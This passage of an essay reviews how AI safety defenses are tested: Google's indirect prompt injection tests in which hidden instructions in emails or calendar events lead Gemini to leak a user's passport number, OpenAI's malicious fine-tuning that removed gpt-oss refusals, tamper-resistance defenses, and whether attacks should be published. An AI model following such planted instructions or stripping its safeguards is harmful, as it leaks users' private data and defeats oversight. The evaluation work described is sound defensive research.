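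The three papers only partly support this criticism. They rarely include attacks designed for their own defenses, but in 2017 hardly any papers on image defenses did either. They do come with working models and use a wide range of attacks. A fairer criticism is that they adopted the rules that produce more results and neglected the ones that might have overturned those results.

### How Google tested Gemini

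Google DeepMind has followed more of the rules. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that the company runs continuously on past, current and future versions of Gemini. Seven of its fourteen authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* with Nasr, so the two papers do not show that the practice has spread widely.

In the tests, Gemini acts as an assistant that can use the user's email or calendar. The user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of an email or calendar event in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini takes an action that sends the correct private information to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, which avoids the unreliable judges used for harmful text. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the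 same instructions have to work in hundreds of conversations that weren't used to develop them.

Shi's team tested eight added defenses on Gemini 2.0, using three methods of generating attacks. For each combination, the team compared attacks developed on the undefended model with adaptive attacks, which were developed on the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. The team suspects that an effect like gradient masking explains the worse results, so it recommends testing with both kinds of attack. This matches the old advice to include attacks transferred from an undefended model.

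Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions, using examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. On a stored set of 1,799 attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 did much better:

| Target and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
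| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The TAP and actor-critic attacks look for instructions written in ordinary language, while beam search tries strings of random tokens. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

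The reported average reduction in attack success of about 47% is the average fall in percentage points across the six rows. This average has the problem that rule 9 addresses, because an attacker would choose TAP, whose success rate on the calendar fell by only 5.4 points. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar, so protection against the strongest attack may not have carried over well to a new tool.

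Adding a written warning to the prompt reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 6.2%. But the warning tells the model never to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wants to send someone a passport number. Shi's team also thinks the warning may fail against attacks that need several actions. Google used the same attack methods to create the training examples and to test the trained model, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

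### How OpenAI tested an open-weight release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

Their threat model is much more demanding than TAR's. The attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialized data, and has a budget for computing that could run to millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this attacker with the company's own reinforcement-learning system. They did the following:

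1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it further on specialized questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles in a simulated computer environment.
4. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

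The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It performed about as well as o3 on average across a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

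This evaluation follows several of the rules well. It has an explicit threat model and an attacker who uses the developer's best methods. The researchers reported confidence intervals and tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, none of which added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. They also listed reasons why a real attacker might do better, such as more varied data or additional pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

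However, the test doesn't show that any safeguard works. OpenAI's case for the release depended on the model being too weak to cause severe harm, and that argument will not hold for a sufficiently capable model. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach that level. They cite TAR as an example of the methods developers might then need.

### Five newer defenses

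Academic papers since 2025 vary more. Five show the range, though they are too few to say how common each practice is:

| Defense | Adaptive test by its developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) | Yes: fine-tuned the model, then supplied the missing information | The attack succeeded |
| SpecDef (Rosati and colleagues, 2026) | Yes: analyzed how an informed attacker would undo it | An attacker can undo it |
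| DLR-Lock (Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) | Yes: several, including one that converts the altered blocks back | None made fine-tuning efficient again |
| Target-free LAT (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | No: seven general attacks | Unknown |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning (Kuo and colleagues, 2026) | No | Unknown |

Two of the three teams that tried to bypass their own defense succeeded, and their papers are more useful because they show where the defense fails. The papers on target-free LAT and abliteration-resistant tuning report improvements over earlier methods, but the original papers on circuit breakers and TAR did too.

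### Is it worth raising the attacker's costs?

Most developers would reply that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and describe it as a way to increase the initial effort an attack takes. Shi and colleagues likewise judge most security measures by how much harder they make attacks, since mathematical guarantees exist only for small models in artificial settings. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke four filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs, think such filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

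Qi and colleagues largely agree, but they object to claims that go beyond the evidence. They distinguish an ordinary user who might remove a safeguard by accident from an adversary determined to remove it. A method that helps only with the ordinary user still has value, and TAR's test with economics text is some evidence of that kind of help.

They cite the ratings given to safes as a model for better claims. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough, and opening the safe with explosives doesn't refute the rating.

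A rating for a language model, like one for a safe, would have to specify the attacker's skill, tools and time. For TAR, it might allow 500 steps of full fine-tuning but no parameter-efficient methods. Within those limits, the attacker could use the tools in any way. TAR's original evaluation came closer to running a fixed list of attacks. The attack that broke TAR most reliably was ordinary fine-tuning with a gentler start. This is why Qi and colleagues want testers to search the whole range of settings that a claim covers.

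The comparison with safes fits less well when attackers can download the model. Delaying a burglar by 15 minutes is useful because an alarm may bring someone to stop him. A company that hosts its own model can likewise close a suspicious account, but nobody can interrupt an attacker working on a downloaded copy.

People share models whose safeguards they have removed. If removing them costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the modified model, that is $10 per person. Raising an attacker's costs is therefore a stronger argument for defenses on hosted models than for tamper resistance.

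Developers who make this argument should also measure the effort and money an attack requires, but few do. Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether defenses work, not how hard they are to break. Shi and colleagues report the number of queries each attack needed. TAP reached its best result on the calendar after 4,320 queries to Gemini 2.0 and after 2,160 to Gemini 2.5. It succeeded on nearly every conversation with both models, so on this measure the new training had not made TAP harder to carry out. Finding a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10.

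### Publishing attacks

Readers learn something from every retest about how to break a defense. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their automated attacks, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because developers would go on deploying defenses that only appear to work. They printed examples of successful attacks, and Qi and colleagues released their code, expecting the overall effect to be positive. Neither group measured the benefits or harms, so these views are judgments.

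Developers can run a published attack on their next defense, and critics can check whether a reported success was genuine. But Nasr and colleagues ask developers not to make beating their attacks the goal, much as Tramèr's group had warned after retesting image defenses.

How much a published attack helps a malicious person depends on what else that person can get. An attacker who breaks the released TAR model ends up with roughly the equivalent of the ordinary Llama-3, which is free to download. The same is true of the released models with circuit breakers and LAT, so publishing attacks on them gave attackers very little they didn't already have. The risk would be greater if a company relied on such a defense to release a model whose undefended version was secret. That company would have good reason to let outsiders test the defense before release.

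Anyone can copy a sentence that makes a chatbot misbehave, but far fewer people can use a method that requires training a second language model. Skilled attackers also share working jailbreaks on social media without waiting for researchers. A company that hosts a model can block a published attack, and researchers can warn the company before publishing. Nasr's team told the companies whose models it used about the purpose and scope of its human tests.

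Researchers who broke image defenses rarely had to consider whether publishing their attacks would cause harm. The attacks made a program mislabel photographs from a public collection, and nobody gained a dangerous ability by repeating them. The researchers could publish everything, as the 2019 guide recommended. An attack on a language model can produce harmful material, so publishing every detail may now cause harm.

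OpenAI compromised on disclosure for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in general terms, reasoning that openness about the process was worth the small help it might give attackers, and did not release the modified models. Withholding the details and the models protects against misuse, but outsiders can't examine the attack or tell whether a better one would have made the model more dangerous. To find out, they would have to develop their own attack, and OpenAI's threat model allowed for a budget of millions of dollars.
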